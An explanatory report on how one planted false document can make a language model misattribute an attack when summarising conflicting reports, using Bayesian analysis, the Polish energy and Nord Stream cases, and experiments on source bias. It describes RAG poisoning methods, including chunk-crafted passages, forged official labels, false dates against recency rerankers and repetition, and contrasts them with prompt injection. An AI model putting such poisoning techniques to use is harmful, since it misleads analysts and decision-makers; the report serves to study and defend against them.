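# Misattribution from one planted document when a language model summarises conflicting reports

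## How reports become an attribution, and where a planted document enters

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an event, such as which state was behind a cyberattack. Analysts make this judgement by comparing reports from many sources. Some analysts now give part of the comparison to a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce new text in reply to a request. The model's answer depends heavily on the reports it receives. A planted document is a false document that someone deliberately puts among these reports so that a model or an analyst will rely on it. Misattribution occurs when the answer names the wrong party.

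Whether one false document can cause a misattribution when many honest reports agree depends on what kinds of report the answer draws on and how they are handled before the model starts writing.

### What an attribution rests on

People who attack a computer network work from a distance, often through other people's machines, so investigators have to infer who they are from the traces they leave. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a briefing for the US Congress, government investigators begin with the attackers' techniques and malware (hostile software), look for the servers that controlled it, and then add what governments and companies know about the likely motive. In its *Threat Attribution Framework*, the security company TrendAI gives a lone internet address a low grade as evidence because attackers rent and reuse addresses. It gives a custom-built program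 for loading malware a high grade because such a program takes effort to write and often recurs from campaign to campaign. The company also assumes that some traces are there to deceive. A false flag is an operation arranged so that its evidence points to someone who did not carry it out.

An attribution can draw on forensic findings like these and on intercepts, which are communications that an intelligence agency has captured. Agencies rarely publish intercepts, so outsiders mostly see the government statements that use them. Press reports relay all of this, sometimes with original reporting.

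A recent attack on Poland's energy system led to most of these kinds of report, and they disagreed about who was responsible. On 29 December 2025 attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. ESET (2026), a Slovak security company, analysed the data-destroying malware and attributed the attack, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a group that the US and British governments tie to Russian military intelligence. A week later, Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, reached a different conclusion in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The servers, routers and traffic patterns it studied overlapped heavily with the infrastructure of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026)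 reports that this group has an assessed link to Center 16 of the Federal Security Service (FSB), a separate Russian agency.

The two teams relied on different evidence. In the attribution chapter of CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the Polish analysts acknowledged that the malware resembled Sandworm's tools, but judged the resemblance too general to show whether Sandworm had taken part. ESET repeated its medium-confidence attribution of the malware in a longer technical post. The British government and EU member states have since blamed the FSB unit in a UK government announcement, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The announcement gives no evidence, so a reader cannot tell whether it draws on CERT Polska's work or on secret material.

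Press coverage made the number of reports even less informative. The attribution in CNA's *Russian military intelligence hackers likely behind December cyberattacks on Polish energy targets* comes from ESET's analysis, so a reader who counts the article and the analysis as two reports naming Sandworm has counted one finding twice. Sources are independent if they learned of the event separately and do not repeat one another. In circular reporting, by contrast, several reports look separate but go back to one origin.

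CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed a further event from that December and described the attack as considerably more complex than initially believed. A report that arrives late or contradicts the rest may therefore be honest.

### Ten reports on a power grid

In an invented case, someone breaks into the control network of a national power grid, and an analyst asks a language model who did it. Ten reports describe the intrusion. Nine name State A: the grid operator's forensic report, analyses by two security companies, a government statement, an agency's published extract from an intercept, and four newspaper articles. The tenth names State B. It looks like a technical analysis by a small research company, with server addresses and a description of the malware, but its author made all of it up to shift the blame.

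Nothing on the tenth report marks it as false, and the other nine are uncertain too. The four newspapers may have found their own informants, or they may have rewritten the government statement. If the intrusion was a false flag, all nine could be wrong for the same reason. In probability theory, how far one contradicting report should move a careful reader depends on how many of the nine are independent. How the model handles the ten reports is a separate question, and it depends first on whether the model receives them.

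### From the collection to the reader

A model's training does not cover an intrusion that happened last week, so systems for this kind of work search a document collection when a question arrives and give the model what they find to answer from. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, from the raw source to the delivered response. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) treats document intake, indexing, retrieval and generation each as a possible point of attack. A planted document must get through all of these steps to influence the answer.

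**Admission.** The document has to get into the collection. If the system searches the open web, publishing a page that its search engine finds may be enough. Planting a document in a closed collection is harder because it requires permission to upload, or control of a site or feed that the collection copies. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques describes a narrower method, *False RAG Entry Injection*, in which the attacker hides a false document, with an invented title, author and date, inside an ordinary one so that monitoring tools miss it. Researchers have worked far more on attacks before retrieval than on defences there. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 insert false or malicious material before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence studies put their main control there.

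**Indexing.** The system then cuts each document into short passages, called chunks, and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A planted report can fail at this stage if it describes the grid intrusion in its first paragraph and names State B in its fifth, because the two may never appear in the same chunk. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by dividing the question's similarity to a document's best chunk by its similarity to the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, about one sentence, the median ratio for documents from three older attacks was only 30 to 34%. A planter can counter this by writing passages that each mention both the intrusion and State B.

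**Search.** The system converts the analyst's question into an embedding too. It then computes the similarity between the embeddings of the question q and each document d, written sim(E(q), E(d)) in *SeCon-RAG* (2025), and keeps the k documents with the highest values. This calculation doesn't measure whether a document is true. To be retrieved, the planted text needs wording close to the analyst's question, and to mislead, it also needs to lead towards the false answer.

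**Ranking.** A document's rank is its place in the list of search results that the model receives. Many systems add a reranker, a second program that compares the question with each candidate passage in more detail and reorders them. A reranker places higher the passages that answer the question directly and make sense on their own, which can push down documents written only to match the search. When Nie and colleagues added chunking and reranking to a simple test system, the success rate of one older attack on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, dropped from 88% to 13% on a set of general-knowledge questions. Because they added both steps at once, the drop cannot be credited to the reranker alone. An attack that the same team designed for the full pipeline still succeeded 92% of the time. Their attacker could insert a limited number of documents, whereas the grid example has only a single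 planted report.

The **context** is the text available to a model when it writes an answer. In a RAG system, it holds the operator's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the top-ranked passages. To affect the answer, the planted claim has to reach the context intact and look no less credible than the passages around it. If the system drops publishers' names, an unknown company's report appears to carry the same authority as a national agency's. If the context has room for only five passages, the model writes its answer without the rest, and may have no sign that they exist.

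At the summary stage, the model writes its answer, and the planted claim has to appear in it. The planter fully succeeds if the summary names State B as responsible. A summary that calls the evidence divided is a smaller success, though it may be enough if the aim is to delay a response to State A. Experiments usually count only full success.

**The reader.** Finally, the summary goes to someone who may or may not check it. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies of such tools and found plenty of work on collecting and analysing material, but much less on verification, reporting and delivery to decision-makers. If the reader misses the error, the summary can do further harm when an analyst files it in the same collection, because it becomes an eleventh document that names State B as responsible.

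### False claims, injected instructions and false training data

The tenth report misleads the model with a false claim about the world, whereas a prompt injection gives the model instructions, such as a hidden line in a document telling it to disregard every other report. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls an injection *indirect* when it arrives in retrieved material and *direct* when the user types it. The weakness that injection exploits is basic to how these models work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that they do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, so text meant as evidence can act as a command.

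A false claim can mislead the model without being mistaken for a command. The model can treat the tenth report as evidence, as its designers intended, and still reach the wrong answer because the evidence is false. A filter that looks for hidden commands will find none in the report. Xu and colleagues similarly note that detecting injected prompts does not by itself prevent someone from poisoning the collection. Some attacks plant a document that contains both a false claim and commands, so their success rates are a poor measure of how often the false claim alone would mislead the model.

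False material can also enter earlier, in the text a model is trained on. NIST gives the example of attackers who buy web domains listed in a published training set and replace the pages there with their own. The falsehood then becomes part of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and the model may repeat it even with no document in the context. Deleting the page afterwards does not remove the falsehood from the model. In the grid case, by contrast, the model learned nothing about the intrusion in training, and the false claim is in a document that an analyst could find and remove.

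### Outweighing, displacing and ending the search

If the model names State B, the planted report may have prevailed over the other nine in any of three ways, and these need different remedies.

All ten reports were in the context, and the model still followed the planted one, which may have outweighed the other nine. In a similar test, *MIRAGE* (2025) put one planted document into a collection of biomedical questions and answers and raised the number of correct documents from one to five. The attack grew weaker with each addition but continued to work. In a separate case about a plane crash, a planted document with invented citations to US aviation authorities prevailed over real news coverage. The researchers attributed this to its greater apparent detail, which is a reasonable guess from one example. If the same holds for intrusions, the made-up server addresses in the tenth report would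 count in its favour.

The planted report may instead have displaced the others, so that the model never received most of them. Search systems return a limited number of passages, and a report made of self-contained passages can fill several of those places. If a search returns three passages from the planted report and two from honest ones, a nine-to-one majority for State A becomes a three-to-two majority for State B. False dates can have a similar effect. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes tests of a reranker that favoured recent documents, in a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question. The reranker reduced the number of answers that followed outdated text when the dates were correct, but it never selected the current document in any of the subject areas tested when the dates were incorrect. The outdated documents were not malicious, but a planter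 who can choose a document's date can exploit the same preference for recent ones. Telling the model to weigh its sources carefully would not help, because the displaced reports are not among them.

Alternatively, the planted report may have *ended the search*. This can happen when the model works as an agent, choosing for itself what to look up next. Palmieri and colleagues describe agents that alternate between reasoning and using a tool such as a search engine, and that read each result before choosing the next step. If the tenth report comes up first and appears to settle the question, the agent may write its answer without opening the other nine. A longer context would make no difference, even if those nine were only one search away. A log of the documents the agent opened would expose the problem by showing that it never opened them. This differs from displacement, in which the agent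 does search but the displaced report still fails to reach the model. How often agents stop too early in intelligence work is unknown, because in the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested agents only under benign conditions, with nobody trying to deceive them.

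## How much one contradicting report should count

Judging whether a model's answer to the ten-report question is a mistake requires knowing what a careful reader would conclude from the same reports. The reader can work this out using probability theory if they can estimate how reliable each report is and how many are independent.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Suppose that State A and State B are the only suspects. The odds on State A are its probability divided by State B's, so odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 80%. Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates a probability before some evidence to the probability after it, takes this form for odds:

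P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

E stands for the evidence, and P(A | E) for the probability that State A was responsible, given E. The first bracket is the prior odds, the reader's odds before opening any report. The second is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing this evidence if State A did it divided by the probability of seeing it if State B did it. Multiplying the two gives the new odds.

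The likelihood ratio measures how well a report distinguishes between the suspects, not how often it is right. A newspaper that blames State A for every intrusion is right whenever State A is guilty, but its article has a likelihood ratio of 1 because the newspaper would have blamed State A whoever was responsible.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested language models against these principles. Evidence with a ratio above 1 for a hypothesis should raise confidence in it, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged. The researchers gave two OpenAI models from the first half of 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions with different kinds of text attached and recorded the confidence each model stated. Supporting text raised it. Text that belonged to a different question should have made no difference, but it lowered GPT-3.5's average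 confidence on trivia questions from 83% to 69%. These models are old, and they may have known many of the answers from training, which no model could in the grid case.

### Nine origins or one

Say that each report on the grid intrusion names the guilty state 70% of the time and the other state 30% of the time. A report naming State A then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3. If the reader trusts the planted report no more than the rest, its ratio is the inverse, 3/7. With prior odds of 1 to 1 and ten independent reports, the reader multiplies all the ratios together:

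1 × (7/3)⁹ × (3/7) = (7/3)⁸ ≈ 879

State A leads by about 879 to 1. The planted report has cancelled one of the nine and left eight standing.

Now suppose the server addresses and the malware description impress the reader, who treats the tenth report as 99% reliable. Its ratio becomes 0.99 / 0.01, or 99 to 1 in favour of State B. The ratios of the other nine reports still multiply to (7/3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1 in favour of State A. Dividing 2,050 by 99 leaves State A ahead by about 21 to 1, a probability of roughly 95%, even though the reader has badly misjudged the false report.

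Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that for someone who already knows who did it, one report doesn't help predict another. Newspapers that rewrite the same government statement aren't independent. If all nine reports come from one source, eight of them would repeat it whether it was right or wrong, so each of those contributes a ratio of 1. That leaves 7/3 for State A against 99 for State B from the planted report, which favours State B by about 42 to 1 (99 / (7/3)). A reader who believed the planted report was 99% reliable would be reasoning correctly in naming State B.

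Most real collections fall in between. If the four newspapers in the example copied the government statement, the nine reports have five origins. If the government also relied on the intercept, they have four.

| Separate origins behind the nine reports | Combined ratio for State A | Odds after one contrary report trusted at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2,050 | 21 to 1 for State A |
| 6 | 161 | 1.6 to 1 for State A |
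| 5 | 69 | 1.4 to 1 for State B |
| 4 | 30 | 3.3 to 1 for State B |
| 1 | 2.3 | 42 to 1 for State B |

A reader seldom knows how many separate origins a set of reports has, and even a small doubt about this can greatly weaken the evidence. If State A is guilty, nine independent sources that are each right 70% of the time would all name it in only 0.7⁹ of cases, about 4%, while nine copies of one report would always agree. Perfect agreement among middling sources is therefore a sign of copying. Suppose the reader gives a 1% chance to a single shared origin and 99% to full independence. The probability that all nine name State A is then 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.047 if State A is guilty, and 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.3⁹ ≈ 0.003 if State B is. The combined likelihood ratio drops from 2,050 under full independence to about 16, because nine independent reports would almost never all be wrong together,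 so nearly all of the 0.003 comes from the chance of a shared origin.

A lone report can rightly outweigh the majority when its author had better access to the facts than everyone else, or when the majority reports repeat one another. Majority rule fails in both cases, as do defences that take a majority vote across the retrieved documents. Always trusting the most impressive source is no safer, because the 99% in the example was only the reader's impression, which the planter had created. Applying Bayes' rule requires estimates of reliability and independence, which the text of ten reports may not reveal. An experiment that marks the majority answer as correct therefore rests on the assumption that the majority reports are independent, or that the researchers know the truth from another source.

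### The chance that someone planted the report

The figure of 99% allows for honest error. It leaves out the possibility that somebody wrote the report to deceive. Let p be the probability that a report like the tenth is a plant, whose author would have named State B whoever was guilty. Its ratio in favour of State B is then

[p + (1 − p) × 0.99] / [p + (1 − p) × 0.01]

With p at zero this gives the original 99. A 1% suspicion cuts it to about 50, a 5% suspicion to about 17, and a 20% suspicion to less than 5. Certainty that the report is a plant brings it to 1, at which point the report should change nothing. (If the reader also knows that State A planted it, the ratio falls below 1, since a guilty state has more reason than an innocent one to shift the blame.)

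The ratio can't exceed 1/p, where p is the chance that the report was planted. If the reader puts that chance at 5%, technical detail can't raise the ratio above 20 to 1 unless the detail also makes a plant less likely. A traffic log that a third party can check might do that, but server addresses that anyone could invent do not.

In the example, if the nine reports are independent, a 5% probability (p) that the tenth was planted raises the odds for State A from 21 to 1, when the tenth is trusted, to about 123 to 1. If the nine share one origin, the planted report's answer remains the more likely one until p reaches about 42%. Suspicion of the tenth report therefore cannot make up for misjudging whether the other nine are independent. A reader who treats every dissenting report as a probable plant would also have discounted CERT Polska's honest finding on the Polish energy attack. The estimate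 of p has to come from evidence outside the text, such as who published the report and how it entered the collection. The same discount applies to the reports in the majority.

### False flags and other deceptions

A false flag corrupts the evidence before anyone writes a report. If investigators at two companies study malware that State B built to resemble State A's, both will name State A, even if they are careful and have never spoken to each other. Their reports are not statistically independent, because the same deception misled both.

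This limits what agreement can prove. Let f be the probability that State B, if guilty, has left traces that lead every honest investigator to State A. The nine reports then have a probability of at least f if State B is guilty and at most 1 if State A is, so their combined likelihood ratio in favour of State A cannot exceed 1/f. If f is 5%, the limit is 20 to 1, however many reports rely on the same traces. A single contradicting report trusted at 99% would outweigh them all by about 5 to 1. Evidence that the false flag did not affect, such as an intercepted conversation between the attackers and their superiors, can raise the ratio above this limit.

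*Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026), a proposal for reasoning about competing explanations, calls the false flag mimicry: the attacker matches the known profile of another group, and the defender chooses countermeasures suited to that group instead of the real attacker. In obfuscation, the attacker leaves traces that fit every explanation poorly, so the defender never reaches a conclusion. In misdirection by overcommitment, the attacker works out which wrong answer the defender is already inclined to accept and strengthens the evidence for it. Pareschi considers this the most consequential pattern because the defender ends up confident as well as wrong. He is writing about the attacker's behaviour in the network, but someone planting a report can use the same tactic by naming the state that the analyst already suspects. The prior odds then favour the false answer before the analyst reads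 the report.

Pareschi proposes withholding a verdict unless the best explanation passes a threshold and leads its incompatible rivals by a set margin. He demonstrates this on an invented intrusion that began with a compromised software update and then lay dormant for about ninety days. A language model proposed three explanations: skilled criminals (scoring 0.832), a patient state intelligence service (0.812) and a state posing as criminals (0.799). All three passed the threshold of 0.75, but the leader was only 0.02 ahead, short of the required margin of 0.10. The method therefore returned all three candidates, with a list of the evidence that would separate them, such as signs that the intruders had tried to make money from their access.

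That is a sensible output for a case like the five-origin row in the table, where the odds are close to even. But the scores are not probabilities, because they combine similarities between short texts with values that experts or the author chose, and an explanation missing from the model's list gets no score. Pareschi also concedes that a successful misdirection by overcommitment passes both the threshold and the margin, and an attacker who wants delay benefits whenever a verdict is suspended.

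### The Nord Stream sabotage

On 26 September 2022, explosions tore open three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines, which run from Russia to Germany under the Baltic Sea. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2022), world leaders quickly blamed Moscow. But in the BBC's account, relayed in DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream* (2026), the West suspected Moscow without accusing it directly. There were reasons to suspect Russia, which had already stopped the gas in Nord Stream 1 and whose navy had reportedly made suspicious movements. According to Semafor, one expert argued that only a state could have carried out so complex an attack, and that the state was "Obviously Russia", a remark that spread widely on social media.

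Many of these judgements rested on the same public facts about motive and capability, so their number added little evidence. By December 2022 the Washington Post had interviewed 23 officials and diplomats in nine countries, and it reported the view that no evidence tied Russia to the sabotage. The Daily Beast's *Western Officials Say Russia May Not Be Behind Pipeline Bombing* relayed the same interviews, so the two articles represent one investigation.

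Two detailed reports went against the common view and contradicted each other. The journalist Seymour Hersh, relying on a single source, wrote that US Navy divers had placed the charges and that the Norwegian navy had set them off. The Washington Post, as summarised in JURIST's *Ukraine plot to attack Russia-Germany Nord Stream pipeline revealed* (2023), described European intelligence about a Ukrainian plan to send a small team of divers to the pipeline between 5 and 17 June 2022, about three months before the explosions. Later evidence fits the Post's report far better. It had the advantage of drawing on information about the planning, while most commentators were inferring a culprit from motive. But Hersh also claimed inside access, and a reader in 2023 could not have judged from the detail in the two reports which was more accurate.

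German investigators have since gathered physical evidence. *StB 60/25* (2025), a custody ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), sets out much of it. Forensic tests found the military explosives RDX and HMX on metal from the blast sites, and later tests found both below deck on the *Andromeda*, a yacht that a middleman had chartered with forged papers. Witnesses had seen the yacht near the Danish island of Bornholm. Polish border records show a man travelling on a forged Ukrainian passport, and an expert matched its photograph with near certainty to the genuine passport of the suspect, Serhii Kuznietsov. The chemical traces, sightings and border records were not copied from one another, so together they should count for more than a stack of articles, although they all reach the public through one investigation.

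The crew carried forged Bulgarian identity cards, kept no logbook and used a boat without the usual tracking system. These precautions hid who they were, but none pointed to Russia. On that evidence, the early suspicion of Moscow came from observers' own inferences, and nothing in the ruling suggests a false flag against Russia. *The Nord Stream Conspiracy*, a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Bojan Pancevski that Semafor reviewed, quotes the former Ukrainian intelligence general who says he oversaw the operation. He still welcomed the false stories because they made Russian revenge less likely.

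No court has yet convicted anyone. The BGH judges found strong suspicion against Kuznietsov, which is enough for custody but does not establish guilt. They also thought it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered the attack, citing the explosives, the documents, the professional execution and the motive, but they did not name the state in that passage. In the Generalbundesanwalt's *Anklage wegen der Sprengung der Nord-Stream-Gaspipelines erhoben* (2026), which announces the indictment of 30 June, prosecutors allege that Kuznietsov, then a Ukrainian army officer, and other soldiers planned the attack on behalf of state bodies in Ukraine.

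The trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026 and should run until February, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026). Kuznietsov and the Ukrainian government deny involvement. UNN's *Nord Stream case* (2025), citing the Associated Press, reports that he says he was serving in Ukraine at the time. His lawyers call the evidence circumstantial. Witnesses have confirmed parts of the yacht's route, but dpa-AFX's *Nord-Stream-Prozess* (2026) reports that a harbour master remembers six people aboard, five men and a woman, while the indictment lists seven.

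Courts outside Germany have also disagreed. Babel's *Підрив «Північних потоків»* (2025) reports that a Polish court refused to extradite a second suspect, partly because it found Germany's evidence insufficient and partly because it saw the attack as part of Ukraine's defence against Russia. Italy's supreme court allowed Kuznietsov's extradition. It rejected his claim to immunity as a soldier partly because no Ukrainian authority had acknowledged the sabotage as a military operation.

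The extent of the Ukrainian state's involvement is the least settled part. In Pancevski's account, amateur divers carried out the attack with about $300,000 of private money, which is in tension with the judges' inference that the attackers' professional skill pointed to state control. He also writes that the CIA called the operation "rogue" in a memo to European agencies, and that German officials tried to find out where the word had come from. According to the Washington Post, European intelligence had made clear that the planners were not rogue operatives. An analyst who received only the memo could have identified the right attackers and still been misled about whether a state was behind them.

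## Experiments on how models weigh sources that disagree

A careful reader of the ten grid reports would ask how many of the nine are independent and how likely the tenth is to be a plant. Researchers have tested how language models handle similar material by giving them texts that contradict each other and recording their answers. The experiments described here show how models weigh ordinary sources already in the context, since nobody wrote the false text to exploit a model or to rank high in a search.

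Earlier work mostly tested one document against what a model had learned in training. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports that in ClashEval, an older benchmark, models replaced their own correct answer with an incorrect retrieved one in more than 60% of cases, though less often when the error was implausible. A single false document can therefore override a model's learned knowledge, but these results don't show whether it can override nine other documents.

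### Which sources models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) tested how the name of a source affects a model's answer. They used 373 fictional people, companies, buildings and other entities, so that no model could know the facts from training. For each one they changed a single fact, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to another plausible value, which gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies, local newspapers, named private people and social media accounts.

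The model saw the two versions as plain tables, which kept writing style from influencing the result, and then a question with two possible answers, A and B. The team ran 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. They didn't use the models' written answers. They took the probability that each model gave to A and to B, first without any sources and then with a source on each table. The source preference, SP, is the difference:

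SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a private person, SP is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any preference the model already had for A. Models also tend to favour a particular position in the text, so the team showed every pair in both orders.

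All 13 models favoured a fact with a source over one marked as having none. When both facts had sources, the models overall ranked governments first, newspapers second, and private people and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both private people and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

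On this evidence, the official label works against the planted report in the grid example, because an unknown research company wrote that report and the nine include a government statement. If the planter put a ministry's name on the report, the advantage would pass to State B. These models were given only the name, so they would have preferred a forged one just as much.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually gave the same ranking as their answers had implied, but with a stronger preference. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, they significantly favoured the source that their answers had gone against.

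### Majority and repetition

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether greater numbers could override the ranking. They paired one government table with a conflicting fact from social media, the lowest-ranked kind of source, and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The results table gives the average change in source preference for each.

| What the models saw on the social media side | Average change, in percentage points |
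|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.90 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.17 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.04 |

All 13 models switched from the government's version to the repeated one when two accounts each supplied a copy of it. They also did so when one account supplied both copies, although this added no new source. When two accounts shared one table, the models kept to the government's version.

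Earlier experiments found that models follow the majority, but in those tests adding sources also meant repeating the same fact more often. Here, the number of sources and the number of repetitions varied separately. Adding a second source without repeating the fact moved the models by about 6 points, while repeating the fact without adding a source moved them by about 30. Under probability theory, an independent source should have the larger effect, because a copy adds no evidence.

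These results are evidence against the claim that one document overrides many. In the grid example, nine reports would name State A as responsible, and this repetition should make a model more likely to blame State A even if the tenth report had a more official label. The effect would be just as strong if all nine had copied one mistaken statement, so a model can reach the right attribution this way without weighing the evidence properly.

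Repetition could also help whoever planted the report. If a search system splits the planted report into several chunks that each name State B, the claim appears several times in the model's input. A system that merges the nine honest reports into one passage with nine names above it might remove most of State A's advantage, judging by the 6-point result. The study did not test either case, and the majority was never larger than two to one.

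*Whose Facts Win?* has other limits. The models had to choose an answer without first reasoning in writing, all the material was in English, and both versions of each fact were equally plausible. Real reports differ in style, detail and plausibility, and any of these could affect a model's choice more than the source named at the top.

Tests with less artificial material mostly found the same pattern. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, recall that models in their earlier tests also tended to rely on the repeated statement when contradictory sentences were hidden in long texts. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, used real web pages. They searched Google for claims that professional fact-checkers had judged, and kept 611 for which GPT-4 found pages on both sides. Three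 open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then judged each claim using the five paragraphs that best matched the question.

Ge and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from one of the three models, Llama-3.1, in a set-up that used expert ratings of news outlets. They report that the model frequently sided with three sources of low credibility against a single authoritative source that contradicted them, but they give no rate. These cases show that following the majority can produce a false answer when the majority has low credibility. Because the sample contained only errors, it can't show how often the model correctly sided with the authoritative source.

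The same team tried a formal vote, in which the model judged each paragraph separately and the most common verdict won. Accuracy was about 80%, but a system that answered "no" every time would have scored the same, because 486 of the 611 claims were false. Giving the model a description of each outlet's record along with its paragraph raised the accuracy of direct answers by only 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. People also found the task hard. Four researchers who judged a sample of 20 claims were right about half the time and often answered "unsure".

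### Training a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried to remove the repetition effect by telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This moved the models back towards the government's version, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking.

They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, which means that they trained it further on examples of the task. They kept an unchanged copy as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to match it. The teacher saw each pair of tables once. The student saw the same pair both plainly and with one table repeated, and training penalised it for departing from the teacher's probabilities in either case:

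loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain pair ‖ student on plain pair) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain pair ‖ student on repeated pair)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term preserves the model's original source preferences, and the second trains it to give the same answer when a table appears twice.

The team trained the student model with newspapers and private people as sources, then tested it on governments and social media accounts, which it had not seen in training. When a government table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a drop of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. These results combine the training with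 an instruction to consider credibility, so they do not show the effect of the training alone.

The method has a drawback when the sources in the majority are independent. After training, the student treated two accounts with separate tables more like two accounts sharing one table, so it also discounted some of the support from a second source. A model trained this way might give the nine grid reports too little weight if they were independent. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked in their setting. They add that duplicates are harder to find in a real collection, and that deleting them without regard to source would be wrong, since two sources that agree may both deserve to count.

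### Cues that could favour a lone report

An official label or a recent date might give a lone report an advantage over a majority. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, a written summary and a series of 16 numbers, both describing a risk that changed over time. One implied that the next value would be high and the other that it would be low, and only one was right. Each setting had 2,000 cases.

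When the two sources covered different periods, the newer one was always correct, and the models followed it fairly consistently. In other cases, the sources covered the same period but differed in reliability. The prompt either included a warning that the observations behind the summary were incomplete or corrupted, or left out half of the numbers. Conflict between the sources lowered most models' accuracy more in these cases than in the recency test.

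Part of that difference may come from the experiment's design. A series with half its values missing can still show clearly whether the risk is rising, so a model has less reason to set it aside than if the numbers were labelled false. Preferring newer evidence was also correct in this experiment, but someone who plants a document can give it a false date. Every trial compared just two sources, so the results can't show whether a model would favour one recent document over nine older reports.

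The models failed most often when the prompt included a forecast from an outside tool. According to the prompt, the tool had analysed the same observations that the model could see. The forecast contradicted those observations and was always wrong. When the observations came first and the forecast second, the Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored close to zero because they followed the tool almost every time. Llama and Mistral models followed it less often. In all the tests, the source that came later in the prompt tended to have more influence.

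Liu and Gao found a related weakness in models that check computer code for security flaws. They gave the models notes, some of them false, that appeared to come from an analysis program. In 16,572 trials with 11 model configurations, falsely stating that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Falsely stating that an existing check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it, whereas the false assurance gave them no reason to look. Models might defer in the same way to a planted report laid out as the output of a malware scanner, particularly if it appeared to settle the question, although neither team tested attribution.

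Models may also give short, structured statements more weight than their content justifies. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired paragraphs with contradictory entries from a knowledge graph, a database that records each fact as two names and the relation between them. They tested GPT-5.1 on 802 simple questions and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it gives. The model scored 90.17 when all the evidence was correct, 68.45 when only the paragraphs were false, and 46.74 when only the entries were false.

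F1 also falls when a model lists both answers, so these drops overstate how often models gave only the false answer. The difference between the drops still suggests that GPT-5.1 gave extra weight to the bare entries. In the grid example, a table row reading "intrusion, attributed to, State B" could outweigh a paragraph of careful reasoning about State A. Some models shifted towards the paragraphs when prompted to reason step by step.

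A source may also have an advantage if its wording is close to the question's, though the evidence here is a single case. Ge and colleagues describe a question about whether climate change had made hurricanes more frequent, for which the search returned one page that supported the claim and one that contradicted it. The model gave the answer from the page that shared more keywords with the question. A planted report already needs such wording for the search to retrieve it, so the same phrases might help it again when the model writes its answer.

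The language of a report can also affect whether a model follows it. Östling and Kurfalı hid two contradictory sentences in collections of news articles. Each sentence named a different person as, for example, the editor of the same invented newspaper. They then swapped the languages of the two sentences, leaving the names in place. If the model switched to the other name and so stayed with the same language, its answer depended on language.

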